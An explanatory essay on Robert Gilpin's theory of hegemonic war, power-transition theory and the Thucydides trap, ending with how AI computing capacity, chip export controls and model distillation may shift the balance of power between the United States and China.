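# Robert Gilpin's theory of hegemonic war and AI's effect on the great-power order

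## How uneven growth leads to hegemonic war in Gilpin's theory

According to hegemonic war theory, the largest wars in history grow out of a mismatch between the power that states have now and an international order that dates from an earlier balance of power. The American political scientist Robert Gilpin gave the theory its best-known modern form in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981). He argued that states grow at different rates, while the borders, rules and rankings among them stay more or less as the last great war left them. Another great war has usually closed the gap.

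Gilpin, who taught at Princeton University, wrote when many Americans thought their country was in decline. The United States had come out of the Second World War supreme economically and militarily. By 1980 the Soviet Union had caught up in strategic nuclear weapons, Japan and Western Europe were competing hard with American industry, and the oil-exporting states had taken control of the world petroleum market. Gilpin listed inflation, balance-of-payments trouble and high taxes as the classic symptoms of a declining power, and saw all of them in the United States. So the book is partly about the America of its time, although its examples go back to the Assyrians. Gilpin did not write about rivalry over artificial intelligence, but later writers have applied his theory to AI, the United States and China.

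Gilpin drew the theory from historical experience and offered it as a framework for thinking about war and change. He said outright that he had not tested it scientifically.

### Power, prestige and the international order

Gilpin defined power as a state's military, economic and technological capabilities, which excludes morale, leadership and luck. Prestige is a state's reputation for power, military power above all, and it lets the state get its way without using force. He compared prestige to authority inside a country, where most drivers pull over for a police car without first checking whether the police could make them. Diplomacy works similarly, because each side has a rough idea of who would win a fight and bargains accordingly.

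States' reputations rest mostly on past victories, and nobody can measure strength exactly without a war. A state may therefore still receive deference that its present capabilities would no longer earn, while a stronger newcomer gets less than it thinks it deserves. Gilpin drew on the British economist Ralph Hawtrey, who thought a country will fight when it believes its diplomatic standing does not match its real strength.

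In Gilpin's theory, the international order has four parts: the division of territory, the ranking of states by prestige, the pattern of economic relations, and the rules states recognise in dealing with one another. Peace settlements such as Westphalia (1648) and Vienna (1815) set out much of this order. The dominant state, or hegemon, does the most to shape the order and does so in its own interest. Weaker states often accept the order because they get security or stable trade in return.

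Power shifts a little every year as economies grow and techniques improve, but borders, rankings, trading patterns and rules can stay the same for decades. Gilpin took the structure of this argument from Marx, who held that productive technology changes faster than law and class relations until a revolution brings them back into line. Gilpin did not share the Marxist confidence that the outcome can be known in advance.

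### The five assumptions and the cycle

The motor of the theory comes from economics. Gilpin treated a state (strictly, the coalition that rules it) as if it weighed the costs and benefits of changing the system it lives in, and he set out five assumptions:

1. The system is stable, or in equilibrium, when no state thinks it would profit from trying to change it.
2. A state will try to change the system if it expects to gain more than it spends.
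3. It will keep expanding, by territorial, political or economic means, until one more step would cost at least as much as it brought in.
4. After that point, the cost of keeping things as they are tends to rise faster than the economy that has to pay for it.
5. If nobody resolves the resulting disequilibrium, the system will change, and a new equilibrium will reflect the new distribution of power.

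These assumptions describe a cycle that begins just after a great war, with a settlement that the strongest states can accept. Many weaker states may hate it but lack the power to overturn it. Uneven growth then redistributes power, making it easier for the rising state to change the order and harder for the dominant state to defend it. Once power has shifted enough for some state to expect a gain from changing the order, the system is in disequilibrium. A crisis follows, and its resolution brings a new equilibrium, which uneven growth begins to disrupt again.

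Most gaps between the distribution of power and the existing order do not lead to hegemonic war. States trade territory, shift alliances and fight limited wars, and the order adjusts and survives. Gilpin thought even a real crisis could end peacefully, though he saw war as the main way such crises had been resolved throughout history.

The second assumption applies to declining states as well as rising ones. Avoiding a loss counts as an expected gain, so a declining state that expects worse terms later has a reason to act. The theory therefore does not require the rising state to be the aggressor.

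### Why dominant powers decline

The fourth assumption is important to the theory because a faster-growing rival would find it much harder to displace a hegemon that could pay for its position indefinitely. Gilpin devoted a chapter to why hegemons usually can't do this.

Gilpin divided a country's income among protection, consumption and investment. Protection covers armed forces, aid to allies and the other costs of upholding the order. Its cost rises because the best weapons become more expensive, people in a rich society want better pay to serve, and rivals grow stronger. Allies contribute less than their share because they know the hegemon will defend the order in its own interest regardless. The burden can vary enormously between hegemons. Gilpin cited an estimate by the political scientists Harold and Margaret Sprout that Britain in the 1860s policed a worldwide empire for the equivalent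 of 1 to 2 percent of average American military spending in the 1950s and early 1960s.

Meanwhile, consumption rises as people in an affluent society expect more, and public spending on their welfare tends to outgrow the economy. Because cutting either the military or living standards is painful, states often cut investment instead, which reduces future growth. Gilpin's standard case was the Dutch Republic, which taxed land to pay for fleets and armies against a growing number of enemies. Food prices rose, workers asked for higher wages, and Dutch goods became less competitive abroad. The Netherlands fell behind Britain, though it did not become poor.

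Innovation slows as well. Each burst of new technology eventually runs out, and the next may well begin in another country. According to Gilpin, steam power, iron and textiles made Britain the centre of the world economy; the electrical, steel and chemical industries then drove the rise of Germany; and cars, electronics and petrochemicals drove the rise of the United States. Mature economies also move into services, where productivity tends to grow more slowly than in manufacturing.

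Finally, the hegemon's techniques spread to its rivals. Trade and foreign investment carry them abroad, and conquest can too, since conquered peoples learn from their conquerors. A latecomer can adopt the newest proven methods without paying to develop them and without old factories to protect. The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron called these the advantages of backwardness. Gilpin thought a state could slow this spread but never stop it, whether the technology was the Byzantines' secret incendiary weapon or the electronic computer. But he did not think the spread was automatic. A complex technique takes longer to copy than a simple weapon, and some societies refuse techniques they could copy. The medieval Muslim empires, for example, never took up artillery on any scale, perhaps because their armies prized horsemanship and looked down on foot soldiers.

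These numbers are illustrative and do not come from Gilpin. Suppose the dominant state's economy starts at 100 and grows 2 percent a year, while a rival's starts at 50 and grows 5 percent. Upholding the order costs the dominant state 6 at the start, and that cost grows 4 percent a year.

| Year | Dominant economy | Rival economy | Cost of upholding the order | Cost as share of dominant economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
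| 0 | 100 | 50 | 6.0 | 6.0% |
| 12 | 127 | 90 | 9.6 | 7.6% |
| 24 | 161 | 161 | 15.4 | 9.6% |

The two economies are level when 100 × 1.02^t = 50 × 1.05^t, which gives t = ln 2 / ln(1.05/1.02), or about 24 years. By then the dominant state is about 60 percent richer than when it started, so it does not look like it is collapsing, but the order takes 9.6 percent of its output instead of 6. If the difference comes out of investment, the dominant state's growth drops below 2 percent and the rival catches up sooner. The result is very sensitive to the growth rates. If the rival grows at 3 percent instead of 5, it takes about 71 years to draw level.

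Gilpin conceded that defence takes a smaller share of national income in modern states than it once did, which weakens the simplest version of the argument for the fourth assumption. His point that defence, consumption and investment compete for income still holds, and the competition is most severe when growth is slow. He also knew of long-lived exceptions. Imperial China kept innovating fast enough to pay for its defence for centuries, and Venice's ruling families held consumption down and moved money between defence and investment as needed. The weakest part of the chapter is its appeal to the corrupting effects of wealth, because Gilpin kept some of this moralising after warning readers not to take it at face value.

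### What a declining power can do

A hegemon in this position can look for more resources or cut its costs. Raising taxes or demanding more from allies works for a while, usually in wartime, but then provokes resistance, as when Athens demanded more tribute and its allies revolted. A hegemon can also extract resources less openly, through inflation or by manipulating the terms of trade. The best solution is to use existing resources more efficiently, but that requires reforming institutions, and the people who benefit from them will resist.

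Gilpin saw three ways for a declining state to reduce its costs. The most tempting is preventive war, in which it attacks the challenger while it still has the military advantage. It can also expand to a frontier that is cheaper to defend, as Rome did in its later growth, though it may end up with even more to defend. The last is retrenchment, which means cutting foreign commitments to fit the resources available. A state can retrench by abandoning exposed positions, sharing burdens with less threatening powers, or making concessions to the challenger.

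Gilpin thought declining powers seldom chose retrenchment because it would hurt their prestige. Pulling back shows everyone that the state is weaker than it was. Allies start looking for better terms from the rising power, rivals press harder, and a retreat meant to save money ends up reducing the state's influence. So leaders put it off, and then often have to retreat under threat, which damages their reputation even more. The argument is plausible, but it depends on what observers infer, and they might just as well see an orderly withdrawal from a marginal commitment as prudent.

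Britain before 1914 was Gilpin's main example of a hegemon that successfully reduced its commitments. It had rivals around the world, but the German battle fleet close to home was the greatest threat, so Britain settled with the other rivals one at a time. In the 1890s it accepted American wishes in a border dispute between Venezuela and British Guiana, and in doing so accepted American primacy in the Caribbean. It allied with Japan in 1902, settled colonial disputes with France in 1904, and reached an agreement with Russia in 1907. By 1914 Britain could concentrate its strength on Germany.

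Britain's retrenchment was a qualified success. It brought the country's commitments back in line with its resources, and concessions to the United States ended a century of hostility. But Britain and Germany could not reach a deal, because neither would trust its security to the other's restraint at sea, and Britain still fought the First World War. Gilpin concluded that states can often adjust peacefully within an existing order, but he could find no case of a dominant power willingly handing over control of the whole system to avoid war.

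### Hegemonic war

Gilpin took the idea of a hegemonic war from the French sociologist Raymond Aron, who had applied it to the First World War. Such a war decides which state or states will govern the international system. It has three characteristics. First, the dominant power and its challenger fight each other directly, and nearly every other state is drawn in. Second, the stake is the governance of the system, whatever quarrel started the war. Third, the combatants accept few limits on how or where they fight.

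Gilpin counted two ancient wars as hegemonic, the Peloponnesian War between Athens and Sparta and the Second Punic War between Rome and Carthage. His modern cases were the Thirty Years' War of 1618–48, Louis XIV's wars between 1667 and 1713, the French revolutionary and Napoleonic wars from 1792 to 1814, and both world wars. In *The Theory of Hegemonic War* (Gilpin, 1988), he later cut the modern cases from five to three by leaving out Louis XIV's wars and treating the Second World War as a continuation of the First. This change shows how much judgment goes into deciding which wars count. Two of the marks of a hegemonic war, scale and unlimited means, are also hard to recognise until a war is well under way.

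Three conditions tend to precede a hegemonic war. First, space closes. As states expand, the empty territory and unclaimed markets between them disappear, and one state's gain increasingly has to be another's loss. Second, a state fears that time favours its rival. If it expects to be weaker later, it may see its choice as war now or war later on worse terms, so the dominant power usually aims to limit its losses. Later scholars turned this logic into a formal model of preventive war. Third, leaders lose control of events, and what they began with limited aims becomes a war that nobody planned.

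This last condition fits poorly with the rest of the theory. The five assumptions describe states that calculate, yet Gilpin doubted that any leader would think the gains of a hegemonic war worth its eventual costs. I think the best way to reconcile the two is to use calculation to explain why the rivals confront each other and why one of them might risk a fight, and accident and passion to explain how that fight becomes a hegemonic war. Disequilibrium therefore makes a great war possible but not certain. Gilpin acknowledged that the theory cannot forecast who will start such a war, when it will come or who will benefit. He compared it to evolutionary biology, which he thought explains the past better than it predicts the future.

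### Athens, Sparta and what power consists of

Power can grow faster in one state than in another. In his 1988 article, Gilpin drew on the Greek historian Thucydides to argue that technology can also change what power consists of, so a state can decline while keeping everything that once made it strong.

Before the Greek wars against Persia in the early fifth century BC, power in Greece rested on farming and land armies, and Sparta had the best army. Then naval power became more important, and commerce grew with it. Fleets took money to build and crew, so finance became a military asset. Walls protected Athens from Sparta's infantry, its main strength. These changes made Sparta's army less valuable without making its soldiers any worse.

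Athens was well placed to benefit from new technology. The soil around the city was too poor to attract invaders, so refugees from wars elsewhere had settled there, and the growing population had to live by trade. A commercial elite had replaced the old landed aristocracy and wanted ships and empire. Sparta could not easily follow because its farms depended on the forced labour of the helots, a subject population, and its rulers feared that trade and foreign influence would set off a revolt. Gilpin attributed the cities' uneven growth to this difference in their capacity to reorganise around technology that was available to both.

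The crisis came when the Spartans concluded that time was on Athens's side. Some historians think Athenian power had already peaked by then. Gilpin considered this largely unimportant because the Spartans acted on what they believed, and by that stage they were deciding only when to fight. But it matters for his theory, because if a mistaken belief about growth can lead to war just as growth itself can, we cannot judge how close a war is by measuring power. Athens, the supposed rising power, lost the war. Both cities were left exhausted, and Macedon later took over Greece.

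A shift like this one changes who governs a system of city-states. Gilpin called that "systemic change", and most of his theory is about it. He used the confusingly similar term "systems change" for a deeper change in the kinds of actors that make up the system, such as the replacement of feudal lordships by nation-states. Technology can also cause systems change. In early modern Europe, artillery, standing armies and ocean-going fleets became so expensive that feudal lords and city-states could no longer pay for them, while larger territorial states could. This shifted power between rulers and also displaced whole types of political organisation.

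## Power-transition theory, the Thucydides trap and the historical record

Power-transition theory is older and simpler than Gilpin's theory. The political scientist A. F. K. Organski set it out in *World Politics* (1958). He pictured states as a pyramid, with one dominant nation at the top, a few great powers below it and many weaker states beneath them. Organski argued that an even balance of power makes war more likely, although most writers at the time thought it kept the peace. In his view, while the dominant nation is far ahead, a weaker rival cannot win a war and the leader has no need to start one. The danger comes when a great power that dislikes the existing order, and had little say in making it, becomes about as strong as the leader.

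In Organski's account, a rising state catches up as it industrialises and its government learns to tax and mobilise the population. Because these changes are internal, outsiders can do little to stop them. Later members of the school defined parity as the period when the challenger has between 80 and 120 percent of the dominant state's power. At the illustrative growth rates used earlier, 5 percent a year for the challenger and 2 percent for the dominant state, the challenger enters this range after about 16 years and leaves it after about 30. If the challenger grows at 3 percent instead, it takes about 48 years to enter the range and another 42 to leave it. The dangerous period can therefore last for decades, which makes the theory a poor guide to when a war might come.

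Gilpin counted Organski's theory among the modern elaborations of Thucydides, and both theories start from uneven growth. But Organski gave almost no role to the cost of upholding the order, and Gilpin's disequilibrium does not require the rival to reach parity. If upholding the order costs the dominant state more than it can afford, a rival with 60 percent of its power may already expect to gain by trying to change the order, while a hegemon whose commitments cost little might be safe from a rival at 90 percent.

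They also differ over who attacks. Organski thought the dissatisfied challenger would, and at first he expected it to strike before it had caught up. That is odd because, as the political scientist Jack Levy pointed out in the 1980s, a state growing faster than its rival would usually do better to wait. Gilpin left the question open, but most of his reasoning suggests that the state losing ground has the motive to attack.

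Power-transition theory gives satisfaction a larger role than Gilpin does. It holds that the United States could pass Britain without a war because Americans were content with most of the British-led order. For Gilpin, a contented state is simply one that does not expect to gain from change, and concessions can alter that expectation. However, he took from the British historian E. H. Carr the point that a dominant state has little reason to make concessions until the challenger can threaten it. By then the challenger wants more, and giving way looks like weakness. Carr thought this had happened with Germany in the 1930s, when Britain and France conceded too late.

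### Tests of power-transition theory

Organski and Jacek Kugler tested the theory in *The War Ledger* (1980). They studied pairs of great powers from about 1860 to 1975 in periods of roughly twenty years, measuring power by gross national product. Their main results concern "contenders", the few states strong enough to compete for first place.

| Power of the two contenders | No major war | Major war |
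|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 4 | 0 |
| Equal, neither overtaking | 6 | 0 |
| Equal, one overtaking the other | 5 | 5 |

Every war between contenders involved one state overtaking the other, but half of the overtakings were peaceful. War tended to follow the overtaking, contrary to Organski's first guess. The pattern rests on twenty cases, and because the table counts wars by pairs of states, its five wars come from a few conflicts, mainly the two world wars. Organski and Kugler found no such pattern among great powers that were not contenders.

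They also found that the losers of major wars usually returned to their old growth path within fifteen to twenty years, which is awkward for Gilpin's theory. If so, a hegemonic war settles the distribution of power for only about a generation, and a longer settlement must depend partly on how the victors used their advantage. West Germany and Japan recovered very quickly after 1945 but did not try to overturn the American order.

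Later tests produced mixed results. Henk Houweling and Jan Siccama (1988) extended the sample to all great powers from 1816 to 1975, used a broader index of capabilities, and again found that overtaking made war more likely. In *Regions of War and Peace* (2002), Douglas Lemke applied the theory to smaller states competing within their own regions. He found that parity combined with dissatisfaction raised the risk of war, though the effect was weaker in Africa and other developing regions.

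Other researchers found a mixed effect or none. J. David Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey (1972) studied the major states from 1820 to 1965 and found that an even distribution of power was associated with peace in the nineteenth century and war in the twentieth. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and David Lalman (1988) found no significant link between the distribution of power and war among European states after 1815. Both studies measured the whole system, not one state overtaking another, so they bear only indirectly on Organski's theory. Richard Ned Lebow and Benjamin Valentino (2009) challenged the theory directly. They concluded that transitions between leading powers in Europe since 1648 were rare and mostly peaceful, and that great wars had more often caused transitions than resulted from them.

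Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. The usual alternative to national product is the Composite Index of National Capability, which combines total and urban population, iron and steel output, energy use, military personnel and military spending. Carsten Rauch (2017) showed that using the two measures gives different transitions at different dates. On the composite index, the Soviet Union passed the United States in the early 1970s and China did so in the 1990s, whereas the Soviet Union never came close to the United States in national product.

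Dissatisfaction is even harder to measure. Researchers have used the similarity of two states' alliances, or unusually fast military build-ups, but a state may build up its forces because it already expects a war. The evidence suggests that rough equality between hostile great powers is probably more dangerous than a large gap, but it does not show that reaching a particular ratio of power causes war.

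### The Thucydides trap

The Harvard political scientist Graham Allison popularised a less technical version of the idea, the Thucydides trap. This is the danger of war when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one. The name comes from Thucydides's remark that the growth of Athenian power, and Sparta's alarm at it, made war inevitable. In *Destined for War* (2017), Allison listed sixteen such rivalries since about 1500 and counted twelve that ended in war. An earlier version had eleven wars in fifteen cases.

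Allison's team tried to include every case in which a major ruling power faced a rising one, and identified these cases using historians' judgments in standard histories instead of a numerical threshold. They counted a case as war if fighting killed at least a thousand people in a year. The four peaceful cases are Portugal and Spain in the late fifteenth century, Britain and the United States in the early twentieth, the United States and the Soviet Union in the Cold War, and Britain and France facing a reunified Germany since the 1990s.

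Critics have objected to several of these choices. Britain, France and Germany have been allies throughout the last case, so their peace is weak evidence that anyone escaped a trap. Japan in 1941 had an economy perhaps a quarter the size of America's and was in no position to displace the United States. The list also omits China, which passed Japan as Asia's largest economy around 2010 without a war. Even the First World War is a doubtful example of the trap. Joseph Nye, also at Harvard, pointed out that Germany had overtaken Britain in industry by 1900, and that Germans in 1914 were afraid of Russia's growth. If he is right, the war fits Gilpin's account of a state that fears time is against it better than a simple contest between a rising power and a ruling one.

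Classicists also dispute the original case. Donald Kagan argued that Athenian power had not grown much in the decade or so before the crisis and that the war was avoidable. Some translators prefer "compelled" to "inevitable". That wording allows a larger role for the decisions Thucydides describes at length, including Corinth's decision to put pressure on its ally Sparta.

Twelve of Allison's sixteen cases, or 75 percent, ended in war, and Lynch (2024), in *The Future of Great Power Competition*, repeated the figure of three-quarters, partly on Allison's authority. Lynch counted transitions that "culminated with, or involved during them" a great-power war. That is a loose standard for rivalries that lasted decades, in centuries when Europe's great powers often fought each other anyway. Without a comparison group of great powers whose relative strength was steady, nobody can tell how much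 the transition added to the risk. With only sixteen cases, a 95 percent confidence interval for the underlying rate would run from about 48 to 93 percent even if the cases were independent, and they are not, since England or Britain appears in half of them. Both of the cases after 1945 were peaceful. For these reasons, 75 percent is not a usable estimate of the chance of war between the United States and China.

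In reply to some of these criticisms, Allison says that his list is meant to be the full set of cases, so the usual objection about biased sampling does not apply. He does not claim that war is certain. He reads Thucydides's "inevitable" as exaggeration for emphasis, and he uses the four peaceful cases to look for ways to avoid war, such as the papal mediation between Portugal and Spain. These replies support the trap as a warning but do not provide the comparison group needed to estimate the probability of war.

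The phrase has become part of diplomacy, mainly on the Chinese side. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), Xi asked in Beijing in May 2026 whether China and the United States could "overcome the Thucydides Trap". Senate Democrats' *President Trump Holds a Bilat with Xi Jinping of China in Beijing* (2026), a transcript of the interpreter's words, includes the same question. Xi also warned at the meeting that mishandling Taiwan could lead to clashes and even conflict. In the ministry's account, Trump replied by praising Xi and promising cooperation but did not address the trap.

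Xi returned to the theme in Washington that September, saying that the trap "can be overcome" (Wang, 2026). Trump opened the visit by recalling that Americans and Chinese had fought on the same side in the Second World War (Garekar, 2026). After the May summit, Allison thought that both leaders recognised the structural risk and did not want a provocation over Taiwan to lead to war (Caixin Global, 2026).

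Xi's words let China present its rise as a fact to which the United States must adjust, and war as a shared error that both can avoid, so they should not be treated as evidence for the theory. The Toda Peace Institute's *China–US Relations After Trump's Beijing Visit* rejects deterministic readings of the trap and describes the relationship as a managed rivalry in which each side constrains the other.

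### The Cold War as a test

The best modern test of Gilpin's theory came soon after he published it. In the epilogue to his 1981 book, he found that a disequilibrium had developed in which the United States still led the system but could no longer govern it as before, and the Soviet Union was the rising challenger. Yet he ended with "guarded optimism" about avoiding a hegemonic war.

Several of his reasons came from the theory itself. New regional powers were making the world more plural, and a gain for one superpower was not always a loss for the other, so political space was not closing in. Washington and Moscow were political and ideological enemies, but America's main economic rivals were its own allies, so the conflicts did not all divide the same states. Most importantly, each superpower had an ideology that predicted its eventual victory, so neither panicked that time was running out.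 Nuclear deterrence reinforced all of this.

Gilpin also saw that uneven growth could harm the Soviet Union. It had a sluggish economy, growing neighbours and restless nationalities, and it might lose the comfort of its ideology. He warned that such pressures could provoke "powerful defensive reactions" from its leaders. Nearly all of the pressures grew worse over the next decade, but they did not provoke a violent reaction abroad. Mikhail Gorbachev let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall in 1989, accepted a united Germany inside NATO, and lost power when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991.

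In *Gilpin approaches War and Change*, Kirshner (2014) took this as a failure of the theory. He thought Gilpin's alarm about American decline had proved mistaken. He found the book's hopeful epilogue out of place after chapters whose logic leads to war, and concluded that "the machine expected hegemonic war, and the machine was wrong". Kirshner still admired the book for its insights, but not for its structural argument.

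One possible reply is that the challenger failed before it could take over. Soviet output never reached half of America's, so on that measure there was no transition for either theory to explain. But Gilpin and many others in 1981 thought they were watching a serious challenge, and if we can identify a real challenger only after it has succeeded, we can't use the theory to get a warning in time. The reply also doesn't explain why the Soviet Union didn't go to war as it declined. In Gilpin's theory a declining state has a motive to fight while it still can, and by the late 1980s Soviet leaders knew their country was declining fast.

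Kirshner's verdict is still a little too harsh. The reasons in Gilpin's epilogue were more than wishful additions, because two of them were the absence of preconditions that his own theory sets for hegemonic war. He also wrote that détente might turn out to be an unprecedented case of peaceful change. But the Soviets did come to fear decline, the precondition that worried him most, and they retreated. The theory needs another factor to explain that, and nuclear weapons are the obvious candidate.

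### Nuclear weapons

The strongest argument that nuclear weapons have ended hegemonic war comes from within Gilpin's theory. A hegemonic war creates a new order by producing a victor who can write the rules. If the war would destroy both sides, there would be no victor and nothing to govern. The realist scholar Hans Morgenthau thought that nuclear weapons had broken the rational connection between violence and the aims of foreign policy. Kenneth Waltz, another leading realist, argued that they make force more useful for defending the status quo than for changing it. Nuclear weapons also make retreat safer. Moscow could give up Eastern Europe, which it had held partly as a buffer against invasion, because nobody was going to invade a country with thousands of warheads.

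Gilpin accepted much of this. In 1988 he wrote that neither side could expect to escape devastation, and that avoiding total war had become a central aim of statesmen. But he denied that this aim had replaced their others. States still wanted things they had traditionally fought for, and they kept preparing for nuclear war. Past hegemonic wars had seldom been planned, so another could still happen even though no sane leader would choose one. He also thought deterrence depended on policy and could weaken, for instance if one side feared that the other was close to a technological breakthrough. His example was the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's planned missile shield.

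In the earlier book, Gilpin had raised a different possibility, that a rising state might use a series of limited wars to change the order piece by piece. If nobody believed the dominant power would risk nuclear war over any single change, deterrence would constrain the defender more than the challenger. He also thought that diplomats might compromise less when deadlock no longer risked war.

The record since 1945 supports the view that nuclear weapons make a great difference. The United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin and Cuba, and then the Soviet collapse, without fighting each other directly. This is good evidence that nuclear powers are unlikely to start a hegemonic war deliberately, but much weaker evidence that they are unlikely to start one by accident. Even with a small risk of accidental war each year, eighty years could easily pass without one.

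### Do declining powers retrench?

The Soviet retreat also bears on Gilpin's claim that declining powers seldom retrench. He wrote that when the choice appeared to be between declining and fighting, "statesmen have most generally fought". Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent tested this claim in a 2011 article, *Graceful Decline?*. They found eighteen cases since 1870 in which a great power fell in the ranking by national product and did not regain its place for at least five years. The declining state retrenched in at least eleven of these cases, and perhaps as many as fifteen, by cutting forces, trimming commitments or relying more on allies. About 40 percent of the states that retrenched later recovered their rank, while none of the others did.

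This is strong evidence against "seldom", but it does not quite settle the matter. MacDonald and Parent studied every great power that slipped a place, while Gilpin was mainly concerned with the one at the top. A middling power may find it easier to step back because fewer allies depend on it and less of its influence rests on prestige. States that retrench may also differ from the rest in ways that help them recover, so the 40 percent figure does not prove that retrenchment works.

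Gilpin's own examples, however, weaken his argument on this point. Besides Britain's retrenchment before 1914, his epilogue cites American withdrawals from Southeast Asia and elsewhere in the 1970s, so both of his modern hegemons retrenched. This leaves a narrower claim, that leaders rarely retrench until pressure forces them.

### Can the theory be wrong?

A criticism that is harder to answer is that no evidence could refute Gilpin's theory. If a great war follows a shift in power, the theory explains it. If no war follows, a defender can say that the disequilibrium was not severe enough or that the parties adjusted peacefully. Levy, who compared several theories of general war in 1985, also criticized defining a class of wars by their results. If a war must reshape the system to count as hegemonic, then the finding that hegemonic wars reshape the system is true by definition.

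Gilpin largely conceded the point. In 1988 he wrote that the theory could not meet a strict standard of falsifiability and needed to be supplemented by other theories, such as cognitive psychology. He compared it to evolutionary biology, but the comparison is generous, since biologists make testable predictions, including about where particular fossils should turn up. He had been more hopeful in 1981, when he wrote in a footnote that a substantial fraction of his ideas could become testable hypotheses, but that the job would take another volume.

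The political scientist William Wohlforth has defended the theory by pointing to those separate parts. Gilpin held that distance, natural barriers and administrative limits did more than rival coalitions to stop empires from expanding. Wohlforth reports that Gilpin's explanation did better when scholars later compared the two over a long stretch of history. He also thinks the book prepares readers for change in a way that theories of stable balance do not. He admits that Gilpin was wrong about Japan's challenge to the United States and never considered the decline of a challenger weaker than the hegemon. But he argues that readers who had known in 1981 which superpower was failing would have found good reasons in the book to expect a peaceful outcome.

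That last argument is easier to make with hindsight, but the general defence is sound. Researchers can check whether the cost of upholding an order rises faster than income, or whether declining states retrench, and Gilpin has done well on some of these questions and badly on others. A single clear case would also refute his claim that no dominant power has willingly handed over control of the system.

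## How AI could change the balance of power between the United States and China

Whether China is still catching up with the United States depends partly on how economists convert yuan into dollars. At market exchange rates, the International Monetary Fund puts America's economy at $32.6 trillion in 2026 and China's at $21.5 trillion, or 66 percent as large. At purchasing-power parity, which values both countries' goods and services at a common set of prices, China's economy is worth $44.6 trillion, 36 percent more than America's.

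Recent trends also differ between market exchange rates and purchasing-power parity. At market rates, Chinese output rose from 41 percent of American output in 2010 to 71 percent in 2020, then slipped to 64 percent in 2025. China's share of world output peaked at 18.5 percent in 2021 and had fallen to 16.6 percent by 2025, according to Statistics Times (2026). At purchasing-power parity, China passed the United States around 2017, and its lead has kept growing. The trends differ mainly because prices rose much faster in America than in China between 2021 and 2025, while the yuan lost value against the dollar. Both changes shrank China's economy in dollars even as it produced more. Market-rate forecasts therefore depend partly on guesses about exchange rates, and the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) assumes that real exchange rates will stay where they were in August 2026.

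DCReport's *U.S. Ranks #2 as China Pulls Ahead* treats purchasing-power parity as the better measure for comparing economic power. That makes sense for soldiers' pay and ships built at home, but China pays world prices for imported oil and chips. Power-transition theory defines parity as a challenger having 80 to 120 percent of the dominant state's power. China's economy is still below that range at market exchange rates but already above it at purchasing-power parity. The United States spends more on its military by either measure. *Understanding change in times of crises* (He, Wivel and colleagues, 2026) cites 2024 figures of $997 billion for the United States and $314 billion for China, and even doubling the Chinese figure to allow for lower prices would still leave a wide gap.

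### The balance in AI

The United States has a large lead in computing capacity and a small one in models (Chivvis and Kahl, *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race*, 2025). Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under President Biden, estimated that about 75 percent of the world's high-end AI computing capacity was in the United States or run by American cloud companies, and that China had about 15 percent.

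Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest for AI. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026, estimates that it has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, Nvidia chips from 2022 that serve as a common yardstick. Epoch, a research group that tracks AI, based the estimate on satellite images, cooling equipment and what is known about Huawei's chips. The site had the equivalent of 19,000 H100s in March 2026, and Epoch expects it to have 141,000 by early 2028.

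China's main difficulty is making enough good chips. AI chips need a fast type of memory called high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and that this gap should narrow to 11 times by 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly three times to nine. Its lead in total computing power would therefore be roughly 200 to one in 2026 and 100 to one in 2028. China's share of existing capacity is much higher than these ratios suggest because it owns many foreign chips and Huawei is not its only chipmaker.

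The United States uses export controls to try to preserve this lead. The Center for Strategic and International Studies' *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls' real target is advanced AI, and that restricting chips is a means of limiting it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warns that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Software is another obstacle for China. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, so developers prefer to train on Western chips when they can get them.

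The controls have not kept Chinese models far behind. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that China would match American models by the end of 2025. That was slightly too optimistic about China. In November 2025 Kahl put the lag at about six months, down from a year or two not long before. A year later the best Chinese models were still some months behind.

One disputed reason for China's progress is distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese companies of distilling their models. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though both firms forbid customers from using it to build competing models. How much it has narrowed the gap is unclear. Kahl attributes China's progress to its enormous amounts of talent and data and its strong motivation.

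The dispute is a modern case of Gilpin's claim that a leading state can slow the spread of its techniques but not stop it. Export controls can delay a shipment of chips, but a company that sells access to a model also supplies examples of its behavior, which competitors can use to train their own models. This method, called distillation, requires a stronger model to learn from, so a developer that relies on it can stay close behind the leader but needs other methods to get ahead.

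How widely people and businesses use AI is harder to measure than chips or test scores. Kahl treats adoption across the economy, adoption by the government and the spread of each country's systems abroad as separate contests. He thinks nearly all of them are closer than the contest over models, and that China is best placed to win in physical applications, where AI runs machines.

### From AI to national power

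Gilpin counted technology as part of power, so a lead in AI is already a lead in one part of power. AI's larger effects would come through the economy, the armed forces and the government. *An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory* (2026), a preprint, argues that power-transition theory is well suited to studying these effects because it already treats power as the product of demographic, economic and political capacity. AI could increase all three by doing work that a shrinking labour force cannot, raising output per worker, and helping a government collect taxes and direct resources. If power is population times productivity times political capacity, a 10 percent gain in each of the last two raises power by 21 percent. The preprint's argument is conceptual, so it offers a way to organise evidence about AI more than evidence itself.

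*AI and International Security*, a 2026 OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, describes three ways AI could change relations between states. It could alter how well states can deter or use force, which resources they need, and how well they understand their rivals. Faster research is important to the first. If AI made undersea sensing advance ten times as fast by 2030, the field would make a century of progress at today's pace by 2040, and America's newest missile submarines, designed to stay hidden for decades, might be much easier to find.

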